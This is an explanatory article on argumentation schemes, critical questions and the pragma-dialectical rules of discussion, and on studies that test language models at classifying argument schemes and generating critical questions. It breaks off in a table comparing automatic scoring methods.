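# Language models that ask critical questions and argue by the rules

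## Argument schemes, critical questions and the rules of discussion

Argumentation theory is the study of how people support claims with reasons and how listeners can tell good reasons from bad ones. Philosophers, linguists and communication scholars work on it. Few of the arguments they study are proofs. People argue about whether a higher minimum wage would help, or whether a doctor's advice applies to them, and formal logic alone rarely settles whether a listener should agree.

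The field has two well-developed tools for checking such arguments. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, developed lists of critical questions, which are questions whose answers could weaken a given argument. Each list goes with one common pattern of reasoning. In the Netherlands, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst drew up a code of conduct for both sides of a discussion. Since 2024, researchers have been asking large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to work with both tools. The tools are much older than chatbots and are easiest to understand in a quarrel between two people.

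### One argument and its questions

Suppose a friend tells you that, according to Dr. Smith, sunscreen is not necessary in May, and so you need none today. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, made up this example to introduce a benchmark that otherwise consists of real arguments. Its pattern is the argument from expert opinion, which Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, lays out like this:

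- Major premise: source E is an expert in a subject that includes proposition A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

A pattern of this kind, with blanks for the particular people and claims, is called an argumentation scheme. Here E is Dr. Smith and A is the claim that nobody needs sunscreen in May. When you fill in the blanks, you can see that your friend never said Dr. Smith knows anything about skin, but left you to infer it from the title "Dr." Theorists call this an unstated premise, which is one the argument needs but the speaker leaves out. To get from "not necessary in May" to "you don't need it today", the argument must also assume that today is an ordinary May day and that your skin is ordinary skin.

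Walton attaches six basic critical questions to the scheme. The right-hand column puts them to Dr. Smith.

| Question | In general | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is the source as an expert? | What training and standing does Dr. Smith have? |
| Field | Is the source an expert in the field of the claim? | Is skin care Dr. Smith's field? |
| Opinion | What did the source say that implies the claim? | What were Dr. Smith's actual words? |
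| Trustworthiness | Is the source personally reliable? | Might Dr. Smith be biased? |
| Consistency | Do other experts say the same? | Do other skin specialists agree? |
| Backup evidence | Does the assertion rest on evidence? | Does it fit the evidence about the sun in May? |

The six questions are a selection for teaching, not a complete set. Walton also lists sub-questions under them, such as whether the source is honest and conscientious, which falls under expertise. An expert witness in court may call for different questions from a doctor quoted in casual conversation.

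Other schemes have their own critical questions. According to *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the commitments of AI agents, the standard catalogue contains about sixty schemes. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) takes two examples from the 2016 American election debates. One speaker argues from cause to effect, saying that Americans are losing their jobs because people are pouring into the country. A listener should ask how strong the general link is and whether other factors are at work in this case. Another speaker argues from a goal to a means, saying that the minimum wage should be raised to make the economy fairer. Here the useful questions are about conflicting goals, alternative measures and side effects. It matters to identify the scheme correctly before choosing the questions, because asking the second speaker about professional credentials,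 for example, would not test the argument.

### Why the conclusion is only provisional

True premises guarantee the conclusion of a valid deduction, whatever else you learn later. They don't guarantee the conclusion of an argument from expert opinion, since Dr. Smith may really be a dermatologist and may really have made the claim, but still be wrong. Such an argument is defeasible, which means that a listener may accept its conclusion for now but should abandon it if a good enough objection arises.

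The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways that can happen. A rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutter is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. In Pollock's example, which Walton retells, you see an object that looks red and conclude that it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

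If you burned yesterday in exactly this weather, that rebuts your friend's conclusion, since it is evidence that you do need sunscreen. If a sunhat company pays Dr. Smith, that undercuts the argument. Dr. Smith is still an expert and still said it, but you have lost your reason to rely on the statement. Learning that Dr. Smith's doctorate is in medieval history would also remove that reason, but it would do so by attacking the unstated premise that Dr. Smith is an expert on the subject. A listener can also attack a stated premise directly, by showing that Dr. Smith never made the statement.

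Most critical questions work more like undercutters than rebutters. They cast doubt on an argument without proving the opposite, so someone can ask them without knowing the answer, which is a large part of their appeal to people who build AI systems. Calvo Figueras and Agerri proposed in 2024 that models generate questions rather than counterarguments, partly because language models have outdated knowledge and invent facts.

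Walton holds that once someone asks a critical question, the argument lapses until its proponent gives an adequate answer. It then stands again, tentatively, and grows stronger with each further question the proponent can answer. Walton admits that this raises a problem. If merely asking is enough to suspend an argument, a stubborn listener can suspend any argument forever, but if every question needs evidence, a layperson can hardly question an expert at all. In Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments, Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon decided separately for each question who has to provide support. They treat some critical questions as assumptions, which the proponent has to support, and others as exceptions, which the questioner has to support. For example, it seems fair to ask "What exactly did Dr. Smith say?" without evidence, while "Isn't Dr. Smith corrupt?"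 seems to need some.

Walton discusses the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who holds that arguments from expert opinion are inherently weak and cites studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that one can accept what experts say tentatively and still question it, rather than simply trusting or distrusting them. That seems right in fields where expert judgement is good. The reply is weaker where the studies are accurate, because there an honest, well-qualified and correctly quoted expert would still be a poor guide, and only asking the question about backup evidence would reveal this.

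### Rules for both sides

Your friend might have a sound argument about sunscreen and still refuse to explain it, mock you for doubting it, or pretend you agreed to it last week. No list of questions about Dr. Smith covers such behavior, but van Eemeren and Grootendorst's theory, pragma-dialectics, does. It treats argument as a rule-governed attempt by two parties to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. One party defends a claim, called the standpoint, and the other doubts it.

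The theory centres on an ideal exchange, the critical discussion, which has four stages. *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998) describes what the participants settle in each.

- **Confrontation.** The parties find out what they disagree about. Your friend says you need no sunscreen, and you doubt it.
- **Opening.** They settle who defends what and which starting points they share. Perhaps you both accept that sunburn is worth avoiding and that dermatologists know about it.
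- **Argumentation.** Your friend brings up Dr. Smith, you put your questions, and your friend answers them or fails to.
- **Concluding.** The two of you establish whether the standpoint has survived.

Hardly anybody argues in this order, and people usually skip the opening stage. The model is a standard for judging real discussions and a way to reconstruct what the speakers left implicit.

Ten rules hold for the parties throughout. ICAR's *Rules*, a reference entry from a French linguistics laboratory, reproduces them in the wording of 2004. In plain words:

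1. **Freedom.** Neither side may stop the other from putting forward a standpoint or doubting one. Oregon State University's *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments* has a typical violation: "Only a fool would believe global warming is real."
2. **Obligation to defend.** Whoever puts forward a standpoint must defend it on request. Your friend breaks this rule by answering, "Well, prove that you do need it."
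3. **Standpoint.** An attack must address what the other side actually claimed. You ask for sunscreen, and your friend scoffs at the idea of hiding indoors all summer.
4. **Relevance.** A defence must consist of arguments, and they must bear on the standpoint.
5. **Unexpressed premise.** Nobody may invent unstated premises for the other side or disown their own.
6. **Starting point.** Nobody may pretend that the parties agreed on something when they did not, or deny what they did agree on.
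7. **Validity.** Reasoning that a speaker presents as logically conclusive must be logically valid.
8. **Argument scheme.** Any other defence is conclusive only if the speaker uses a suitable scheme and applies it correctly.
9. **Concluding.** After a failed defence the speaker gives up the standpoint, and after a conclusive one the doubter gives up the doubt.
10. **Language use.** Both sides must speak clearly and may not deliberately misread each other.

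In pragma-dialectics, a fallacy is a move that breaks one of these rules. Elsewhere, the word usually means a faulty argument of a recognised type, such as the personal attack. The two usages only partly overlap.

Studies may use different versions of the rules. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst published seventeen rules in 1984 and later cut them to ten. The 1996 version, reprinted in *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002), lists the rules on validity and on schemes in the opposite order from the later version. Its validity rule is also stricter, requiring every argument to be valid or to become valid once the speaker spells out the missing premises.

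*The Rabbit In The Hat* sets out two tests that van Eemeren and Grootendorst proposed for the ten rules. The rules should work, as measured by whether they exclude the classical fallacies, and people who want to settle a dispute should be able to accept them. The essay also restates the rules as rights, which makes their logic easier to see. Your right to put forward a standpoint comes with a duty to defend it, and if you exercise your right to doubt mine, you must criticize what I really said.

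*Pragma Dialectics and the Function of Argumentation* (2006) raises a more basic worry. It classes the theory as consensualistic because the theory treats ending disagreement as the aim of arguing, and it asks what that aim has to do with acquiring true or justified beliefs. The worry is serious because two people who start from the same false belief about sunlight can follow all ten rules and still agree on a false conclusion.

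### How the two tools fit together

Critical questions test a single argument, and they can be applied even when nobody is there to answer, as with an argument printed on a poster. The discussion rules govern how both parties behave, including the party asking the questions. The eighth rule, on schemes, connects the two. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) explain in *Argument schemes* that checking whether a speaker has used a scheme correctly means asking its critical questions, and that the parties should agree in the opening stage on which schemes they will allow. The defender then has to secure both the content of the argument and its force as a justification, whereas an attacker needs to defeat only one of them. The concluding rule offers some protection from a stubborn listener, who must eventually either press a real objection or withdraw the doubt.

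Van Eemeren and Garssen sort arguments into three broad families rather than using Walton's catalogue. The families differ in whether the reason is a sign of what the standpoint claims, is comparable to it, or causes it. If someone argues that cameras will work in the Amsterdam metro because they work in the London underground, the basic question is whether the two systems are comparable. Each subtype has more specific questions.

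### Persuasion and manipulation

Both tools presuppose that the speaker is at least trying to give reasons. Speakers who aren't are often manipulating, and philosophers have had trouble defining manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) contrasts it with both rational persuasion and coercion, and sorts the main theories into three groups, which hold that manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people, or puts pressure on them. Each has counterexamples. Most people would call nagging manipulative, even though it hides nothing and tricks nobody. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs works on the feelings, but most people would not call it manipulative.

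As a working definition, manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, whereas legitimate persuasion offers reasons that the person can examine and reject. Claudia Mills, whom the encyclopedia quotes, gives the account closest to argumentation theory. She says a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". Walton describes such a case, in which a clever speaker exploits our deference to experts by making anyone who questions them look presumptuous. Critical questions are a natural defence against this kind of manipulation. They help much less when a surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate and not a 10% death rate, because both figures are true and it is the framing that influences the patient.

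Mills's definition also requires the manipulator to know that the reasons are bad, and it is unclear whether software can know this. The encyclopedia lists several ways to avoid this problem. One is to drop the requirement of intent. Another, which Michael Klenk defends, is to look for a lack of concern about whether the influence reveals good reasons. The working definition depends on how the influence operates, so one can apply it to a chatbot without first deciding what the chatbot intends.

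### What researchers ask language models to do

The simplest job for a model is to identify the scheme in a text. *R-Debater* (2025), a system that generates debate speeches, has a model label each utterance with schemes such as argument from example and give a reason for each label. A second job is to ask the critical questions. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), the winning entry in a competition on this task, pairs schemes with question templates, so that an appeal to popular opinion prompts a question about whether the majority might be mistaken. Researchers also have models judge arguments by checking whether a speaker has answered the questions or broken one of the ten rules. In a debate, the model defends a standpoint and has the same duties as a human opponent. It can also moderate other people's discussion, keeping it within the rules without taking a standpoint of its own.

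## Identifying the scheme behind an argument

Each of Walton's argumentation schemes has its own list of critical questions, so choosing which questions to ask about an argument requires identifying its scheme. In scheme classification, a model receives a short argument, often with the topic of the debate it comes from, and picks its scheme from a fixed list.

Walton distinguishes two tasks: telling arguments apart from other kinds of writing, such as explanations, and identifying the type, or scheme, of each argument. Software that labels one sentence as a claim and the next as its premise has not yet identified how the premise is supposed to support the claim. In most of the experiments below, people had already picked out the arguments, so the scores measure only how well schemes are identified.

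### One sentence, two schemes

In a debate on the website Kialo about whether people had a right to go without masks in public during the pandemic, someone wrote, "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO." Annotators labelled the sentence an argument from expert opinion. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025) point out that it can also be read as an argument from consequences, which recommends an action because its results will be good. The table applies both schemes to the sentence. Its questions about consequences follow the templates in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*.

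| | Expert opinion | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Stated premise | The WHO says that masks reduce transmission. | Wearing masks reduces transmission. |
| Unstated premise | The WHO is an expert on transmission. | Less transmission is a good result. |
| Conclusion | Masks reduce transmission. | People should wear masks. |
| Critical questions | What exactly did the WHO say? Do other experts agree? What evidence does the claim rest on? | How likely is the benefit? Do any harms outweigh it? Is it right to call the result good? |

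Both readings are correct. The WHO's word supports the claim that masks work, and that claim supports a policy. But a listener who trusts the WHO completely may still wonder whether the benefit justifies the restriction, and only the right-hand column prompts that question. *R-Debater* allows for such cases by letting its labelling agent attach several schemes to one utterance, while most experiments on scheme classification allow only one.

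### Why trained people disagree

Besides its sixty or so main schemes, Walton's catalogue has over 100 sub-schemes, according to *Multi-Class versus Means-End* (Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein, 2025). Some are very similar. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a numbered list in which argument from waste is number 24 and argument from sunk costs is number 25. For example, a student might say, "I've put three years into this degree, so I should finish it." A reader can't tell from this sentence alone whether the student means that quitting would waste the three years, which is an argument from waste, or that the earlier commitment settles the matter, which is an argument from sunk costs.

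Speakers also leave out parts of an argument that would identify its scheme. On the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, a speaker said that we need to "embed the successes that we have had" and that there is still work to do. *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue* (Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence, 2025) classifies this as an argument from waste. To recognise the scheme, you have to notice that "embed" implies the successes could be lost, and then supply the premise that losing them would be bad.

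Ruiz-Dolz and Kikteva or Lawrence, or any other pair of specialists, can easily differ over such a case.

Two of the three labelled the arguments for a collection called QT-Schemes. On a 12% sample, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They started with 891 arguments from five episodes and could assign a single scheme to only 441.

When specialists agree this little, some of the answers counted as errors in the results below will be defensible. A test built from the 441 also leaves out the half of the material that did not fit a single scheme, which a system working on live debate would still have to handle.

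### Textbook arguments and real ones

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tested seven models on EthiX, a collection of 686 arguments from Kialo debates on ethical questions, sorted into seven schemes. Five were large for their time (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2), and two were smaller (Llama 3.2 and Mistral). In the zero-shot condition the prompt contained only instructions, and in the few-shot condition it also included two labelled examples of each scheme.

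The usual score in this work is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each scheme. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a rare scheme counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a scheme combines precision (the share of arguments labeled with the scheme that actually use it) and recall (the share of arguments using the scheme that were labeled with it).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, scoring 0.56 with instructions alone and 0.65 with examples and short descriptions of the schemes, which ChatGPT had written. Llama 3.2 never scored above 0.26. Claude's best score was only slightly higher than the 0.63 that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite from earlier work on EthiX for ERNIE, an older and much smaller language model that researchers had trained for the task. They also cite a score of 0.53 for BERT, another small model trained for the task.

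Models did much better on the machine-written arguments in NLAS, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote to order following Walton's definitions. On the four schemes that NLAS and EthiX share, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 1.00 on the machine-written arguments, while no model got above 0.72 on the human ones. In the machine-written arguments, the scheme is almost explicit. One begins with the statement that Dr. Nora Volkow "is an expert in neuroscience", whereas the Kialo user wrote only "according to WHO".

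Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues tested how well a model trained on such textbook arguments handles real debate. They trained RoBERTa, another small language model, on NLAS and tested it on one *Question Time* episode. They trained a second version on NLAS arguments cut into incomplete pieces, to imitate how people talk. They then trained some versions further on 331 real arguments from the other four episodes. Separately, they prompted larger models, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did best. The right-hand column shows results for an easier task, in which the model only had to choose among eight families of related schemes.

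| Model and preparation | Macro F1, single schemes | Macro F1, eight families |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, complete textbook arguments | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa, textbook fragments | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa, fragments and then real debate | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3, scheme or family descriptions only | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3, textbook examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3, real debate examples | 0.22 | 0.32 |

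Training on textbook examples barely helped the model name single schemes. It helped much more with families of schemes, especially once the model had also been trained on fragments and some real debate. The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight because the test episode had only 100 arguments, and nine schemes had one argument each. Getting one of those right or wrong can change the macro score by about 0.04, so a couple of arguments could explain why Llama appeared to do better with textbook examples.

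A family label is also less useful than a scheme label, because schemes in the same family can need different critical questions. Expert opinion, position to know and witness testimony share a family, and questions about the source's honesty suit all three. But cause to effect shares a family with arguments from an established rule, which have no causal link to question.

### How much the missing parts matter

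About half of the arguments in EthiX have an unstated premise or conclusion, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues scored the models on that half separately. The effect was small, with Claude's best score at 0.62 on that half and 0.65 on the whole collection. Given examples but no descriptions, Claude scored 0.57 on that half against 0.61 overall, and Mistral scored 0.29 against 0.35, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

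These figures probably understate the difficulty. They compare the incomplete arguments with the whole collection, which includes them, rather than with the complete arguments. More importantly, the missing part was mostly the conclusion, and the prompt included the debate question. If the question is whether to abolish the death penalty, a model can easily infer the conclusion of a remark about the suffering of victims' families. The question gives no such help with an unstated premise, as in the *Question Time* example. RoBERTa's gain from training on fragments suggests that incompleteness does matter in real debate.

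Models can do well when they choose from given options. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 argumentation tasks in one benchmark. In one task, the model is given a claim, a reason and two possible unstated assumptions, and has to pick the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. Llama 3.3 scored 0.91. Choosing between two assumptions is far easier than coming up with one, but the result shows that the model has some grasp of how reasons connect to claims even when it cannot name the scheme.

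### Guiding a model step by step

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps before it answers, but it mostly failed to help the larger models. Claude's zero-shot score on EthiX dropped from 0.56 to 0.50. Mistral improved, by as much as 0.15 on the version with four schemes.

People who label arguments have a more specific aid, the Argument Scheme Key. Visser and colleagues published this decision tree in 2021. It takes an annotator through a series of two-way choices, and Heinrich and colleagues report that such trees improve agreement between people. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, follow a version cut down to four schemes and three questions:

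1. Is the conclusion about a course of action? If so, the scheme is consequences.
2. If not, does the argument explicitly mention values? If so, it is an argument from values.
3. If not, does it rely on a causal relation? If so, it is cause to effect, and otherwise it is an argument from example.

The tree made the model worse. On EthiX, its macro F1 was 0.63 when it chose directly among the four schemes and 0.44 when it followed the tree. On arguments from a 2016 American presidential debate, the score fell from 0.44 to 0.33. The drop was smaller with a BERT classifier trained for each question, from 0.72 to 0.68 on EthiX. Each score is based on only 40 arguments, ten per scheme, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

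The tree has the advantage of showing where the model went wrong. On EthiX, GPT-4o-mini answered the first question correctly for only three of the ten arguments from consequences, probably because people on Kialo often leave out the conclusion, so the model had to judge an unstated one. Later steps also cannot correct a mistake at the first. The annotators of both collections had used the same tree, so a mismatch between the tree and the correct labels cannot explain the result.

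Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also wrote the Key's criteria into their prompts as reasoning steps and saw no meaningful improvement. Neither experiment included the reasoning models released since, which may follow such a procedure better.

### Models beside human annotators

*LLMs as annotators of argumentation* (Lindahl, 2025) set a harder task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 30 Swedish newspaper editorials, found the arguments themselves, marked the premises and conclusions, and chose among 30 schemes. Two people with a background in linguistics had already done the same work.

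The two people agreed very little, even about where the arguments were. Their agreement on whether a given word belonged to an argument was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The two models, Claude and GPT-4o, reached 0.26 with each other. One person found 345 arguments and the other 195, while Claude found 372 and GPT-4o found 187. So labelling claims and premises is the easier task only when someone has already marked out the text.

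These alpha values do not measure agreement on schemes. Lindahl could compare schemes in only a few cases, because just 25 arguments had the same conclusion across annotators, and only six of those shared a premise. In these cases, the models often chose the same scheme as each other, while the people disagreed more often. GPT-4o labelled 31% of its arguments as consequences, and its second most common label was argument from example, which neither person used.

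One annotator and two models read the same editorial passage in three different ways. The passage stated first that the individual voter is sovereign on election day, and second that this is the foundation of democracy. The annotator took both statements as reasons for the editorial's appeal to vote, and labelled the passage an argument from consequences. GPT-4o took the first statement as support for the second and labelled the argument popular opinion. Claude took the second as support for the first and labelled the argument position to know.

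Lindahl concludes that the models annotate much as people do, Claude more so than GPT-4o. This fairly describes the numbers, but annotating as people do is a low standard. The two models may also agree with each other because they were trained similarly, so their agreement does not show that their shared answers are right.

### Results from 2026

Scheme classification was one of the tasks that models struggled with in ArgBench. The task uses seven labels, including "means for goal", "from consequence" and "source authority". With four examples in the prompt, Mistral-22b scored 0.23, Qwen3-32b 0.25 and Llama 3.3 0.26. Llama did better without examples, at about 0.33. Llama also scored 0.87 at detecting personal attacks, so it does not fail at argument tasks in general.

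The scores of 0.65 in 2025 and 0.33 in 2026 come from different labels and different models, so the gap does not show a decline. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report that the makers of the underlying dataset used RoBERTa to attach its scheme labels, so some of the reference answers may be wrong. The step-by-step scores are also affected by a limit that Ajjour and colleagues set on output length. Qwen3-32b reached the limit on 78% of the reasoning items, and they assigned those items random labels. They also tested GPT-4.1, which had the best average on the reasoning tasks, but do not report its scheme score separately. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

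*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, September 2026) tested a small trained classifier on arguments that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to follow prescribed schemes. The classifier picked the label that matched the scheme 85.9% of the time, although its labels were names of fallacies and the arguments were meant to be sound. This result looks far more encouraging, but like the near-perfect scores on NLAS, it comes from arguments a model wrote from explicit instructions, so it is weak evidence of how well a classifier would identify schemes in arguments people write.

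Touché, a series of competitions on argumentation, included scheme classification in 2026 but replaced Walton's long list of schemes with two broad distinctions. One is whether an argument is about what to do or what to believe, and the other is whether its support is internal or external to the subject. These labels should be easier to assign, but choosing the critical questions then takes more work.

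### What a wrong label costs

Claude's best result on EthiX corresponds to 65 correct labels in 100. A system that relied on those labels would take its questions from the wrong list for about a third of the arguments. Sometimes this hardly matters, as with the student who wants to finish the degree, who should probably answer the same questions whether the argument is labelled waste or sunk costs.

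The models in that experiment also often mistook expert opinion for consequences or example, which is a more serious error. A system that made this mistake with the WHO sentence would generate questions about the side effects of masks and none about what the WHO had said. It would then miss the kind of manipulation that Walton describes, in which a speaker exploits the listener's respect for experts.

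A wrong label can also produce false reassurance. In *TRACE*, the scheme determines which critical questions apply, and part of an argument's score is the share of those questions that have answers. If the label is wrong, an AI agent could answer every question and get full marks for coverage even though nobody had tested the step its argument depends on.

A mistaken label does a different kind of damage when a system uses the scheme to fill in a speaker's unstated premises. Claude labelled the election editorial as an argument from position to know, which requires a premise that some source is well placed to know the truth, but the newspaper had not appealed to any such source. A system that added this premise and then attacked it would break the fifth rule of critical discussion, which forbids inventing unstated premises for the other side.

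## What makes a critical question useful, and how it is measured

A system can also skip the scheme and prompt a language model for critical questions directly. The model can generate any number of questions, so someone has to decide which are worth asking. Walton's lists aren't enough to decide this, because they are incomplete and a question missing from them may still be a good one.

In 2024 Calvo Figueras and Agerri could find no working test for a valid critical question, so they proposed one. An annotator reads the question with the argument and answers yes or no to "Can the answer to this question diminish the acceptability of the argument?" If the argument relies on Dr. Smith's advice about sunscreen, asking whether Dr. Smith is a dermatologist passes, because the answer might be that Dr. Smith is a historian. Asking for Dr. Smith's first name fails, because no answer would weaken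 the argument. In a small trial, the agreement between two annotators was 0.65.

### Sorting 495 questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri tried the test on 21 interventions, or speakers' turns, from the 2016 American election debates and *The Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme. Earlier researchers had marked the arguments in these texts and identified their schemes. Annotators wrote 129 questions about 51 of the arguments by filling in Walton's question templates by hand. Two open models from 2023, Llama-2 and Zephyr, produced 495 questions about the same texts. Sorting these questions took four steps.

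1. The researchers removed 187 outputs that did not suit the text. Of these, 66 were so general that they would fit any argument, 50 introduced a concept the speaker had not mentioned, and 46 attacked a claim the speaker did not hold. Many of the rest weren't questions at all.
2. They paired the remaining 308 questions with the marked arguments. Only 191 questions fitted an argument, but some fitted several, so there were 294 pairs.
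3. They compared each pair with the filled-in templates for that argument. In 52 pairs, the model had asked about the same weak point as one of Walton's questions, and these counted as valid straight away.
4. They put the other 242 pairs to the acceptability test, and 155 passed.

That left 207 valid pairs. They contained only 137 different questions, or 28% of the original 495, because one question can belong to several pairs.

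This percentage probably understates how many questions were good. The second step removed 117 relevant questions only because they fitted no marked argument. The study covered 18 schemes, so some of those questions may have been sound objections to arguments that nobody had marked. The prompts were also very plain, but adding a definition of critical questions made the results worse. The relevant share of Zephyr's outputs fell from 68% to 29%, and a third of all its outputs became generic questions such as "What assumptions is the argument making?"

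The comparison with Walton's templates matters more today than the success rate of two old models. Only a quarter of the valid pairs, 52 of 207, matched a template question. In 34 pairs the model asked for a clearer definition of a term. Both annotators considered such requests valid, but none of the template questions made them. The models asked about exceptions less often than the templates did (3% of valid pairs, against 18% of template questions), and also about sources (3% against 11%). A model working alone could therefore easily fail to ask who Dr. Smith is. Calvo Figueras and Agerri concluded that a reference collection should draw on both methods.

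### Useful, unhelpful and invalid

They built that collection for their 2025 benchmark. Its 220 interventions average 738 characters and come from the election debates, *The Moral Maze*, Reddit threads and an online discussion of airline rules. Filled-in templates and Llama 3 produced 4,976 questions, about 22 for each intervention. Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation then judged the questions, starting from "Can this question be used to undermine the arguments given in the intervention?" Unlike in 2024, the judges didn't have to tie each question to an argument marked beforehand.

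Calvo Figueras and Agerri illustrate the three labels with an intervention from a *Moral Maze* discussion of capitalism. The speaker says that an earlier form of capitalism "wasn't generating sufficient surpluses", and that money therefore did not flow into industry, which wasn't profitable enough in the developed world.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge an argument in the text. | "How is 'sufficient surpluses' defined, and how would one measure it?" | On another definition, the surpluses might have been sufficient. |
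| Unhelpful | The question is valid but unlikely to challenge any argument. | How does the speaker define "the developed world"? | The definition is not central to the argument. |
| Invalid | The question cannot challenge any argument in the text. | "Does this argument support Socialist policies?" | The speaker never mentioned socialist policies. |

The useful question and the unhelpful one both ask for a definition, so a reader can tell them apart only by working out which of the two terms the argument depends on.

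An annotator who called a question invalid had to choose one of five grounds:

- The reasoning behind the question is wrong.
- The question has nothing to do with the text.
- It introduces a concept that the text does not contain.
- It is so general that it would fit any text.
- It does not criticise any argument, as when it merely tests reading comprehension.

Annotators who labelled a question "unhelpful" had to write a short explanation, typically that the answer is common sense or that the text already gives it. In the first two trial rounds, which did not have this requirement, agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.19 and then 0.26. It rose to 0.54 in the third round, when the researchers introduced the requirement. Each round covered 250 questions. The researchers credit the requirement for the improvement, but by then the annotators had also had two rounds of practice and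 clearer definitions. An agreement of 0.54 is moderate, so the finished collection must contain many labels that another careful reader would dispute.

Rejecting questions because they introduce new concepts is also debatable, since good objections often come from outside the text. In the 2024 study, Calvo Figueras and Agerri explained that new topics may bring in the model's own biases, which is a fair concern, but the rule can exclude the better question. When a politician wants to raise the minimum wage to make the economy fairer, Walton's template gives the question "Are there alternatives?" A sharper listener might ask whether tax credits would do more for the poor. The politician never mentioned tax credits, so an annotator who follows the guidelines strictly would have to reject that question and accept the vaguer one.

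### How a new question gets its score

A program can use labelled reference questions to score new ones without a human judge. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in a competition built on the benchmark.

1. The system under test reads an intervention and writes exactly three questions.
2. A small language model turns each new question, and each reference question for that intervention, into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
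3. The program computes the cosine similarity between the new question N and every reference R, which is cos(R, N) = (R · N) / (‖R‖ ‖N‖). The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.
4. The program finds the most similar reference. If the similarity is above 0.65, the new question takes that reference's label. Otherwise it gets the label "not able to evaluate".
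5. Each useful question earns a third of a point, and unhelpful and invalid ones earn nothing. The system's overall score is its average over all interventions.

Suppose one system generates three questions about the capitalism intervention: what evidence there is that surpluses were insufficient, how to define and measure "sufficient surpluses", and whether something else explains why the money did not go into industry. All three are useful, so its answer scores 1. Another system generates a question about socialist policies (invalid), one about the meaning of "the developed world" (unhelpful), and one about which industrial activities the speaker means and how they relate to this form of capitalism (useful). Only one of the three is useful, so its answer scores 0.33.

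Since the program scores every question separately, three rewordings of one useful question would also score 1. A question that could defeat the whole argument scores no higher than one that could only weaken it slightly. The similarity threshold also causes errors, because questions with similar wording can be about different things, as the two requests for definitions are. Raising the threshold would prevent some false matches but leave more questions without a label. Calvo Figueras and Agerri chose 0.65 as a compromise.

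Evaluators treat unmatched questions differently. In the competition, the organisers read these questions and labelled them by hand, which raised the winning system's score from 50.0% to 67.6%. The system had written 102 questions, so 18 of them must have been useful questions that the program could not match. HiTZ's *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, run by the Basque research centre behind the benchmark, counts every unmatched question as invalid. Two scores for the same system can therefore differ by many points for this reason alone. The leaderboard's rule also penalises original questions most, because a good question that nobody has asked before earns no credit.

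Scores also depend on which part of the benchmark a system is tested on. The test set consists of 34 interventions, whose reference questions HiTZ keeps secret so that models cannot learn them in training. For this set, Calvo Figueras and Agerri chose the interventions with the most even mix of labels. Its reference questions are 43% useful, 31% unhelpful and 26% invalid, compared with 67%, 22% and 11% in the other 186 interventions.

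The even mix makes the test harder and more informative. If a system's questions matched references at random, about 67% would count as useful in the public part but only 43% in the test set. The same performance therefore looks much better on the public part than on the test. The test is also small, with three questions for each of 34 interventions, so each question is worth about one percentage point.

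### Matching is easier than judging

To measure how closely automatic scoring agrees with people, Calvo Figueras and Agerri had Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 write new questions for the test interventions. A person matched each new question to the reference question that asked for the same information or, if there was none, labelled it using the guidelines. A second person repeated some of this work, and agreement between the two was about 0.59, so an automatic method is unlikely to agree with people much more closely.

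The researchers then automated the matching in several ways, including the cosine method described above. In another, they showed a language model the new question with all the references and asked which reference, if any, was aimed at the same information. The table gives each method's kappa with the human results. In the first column of figures, questions without a match stay unmatched, while in the other two a person has labelled them.

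| Matching method | Human matches only | All human labels, original references | All human labels, added references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.28 | about 0.40 |
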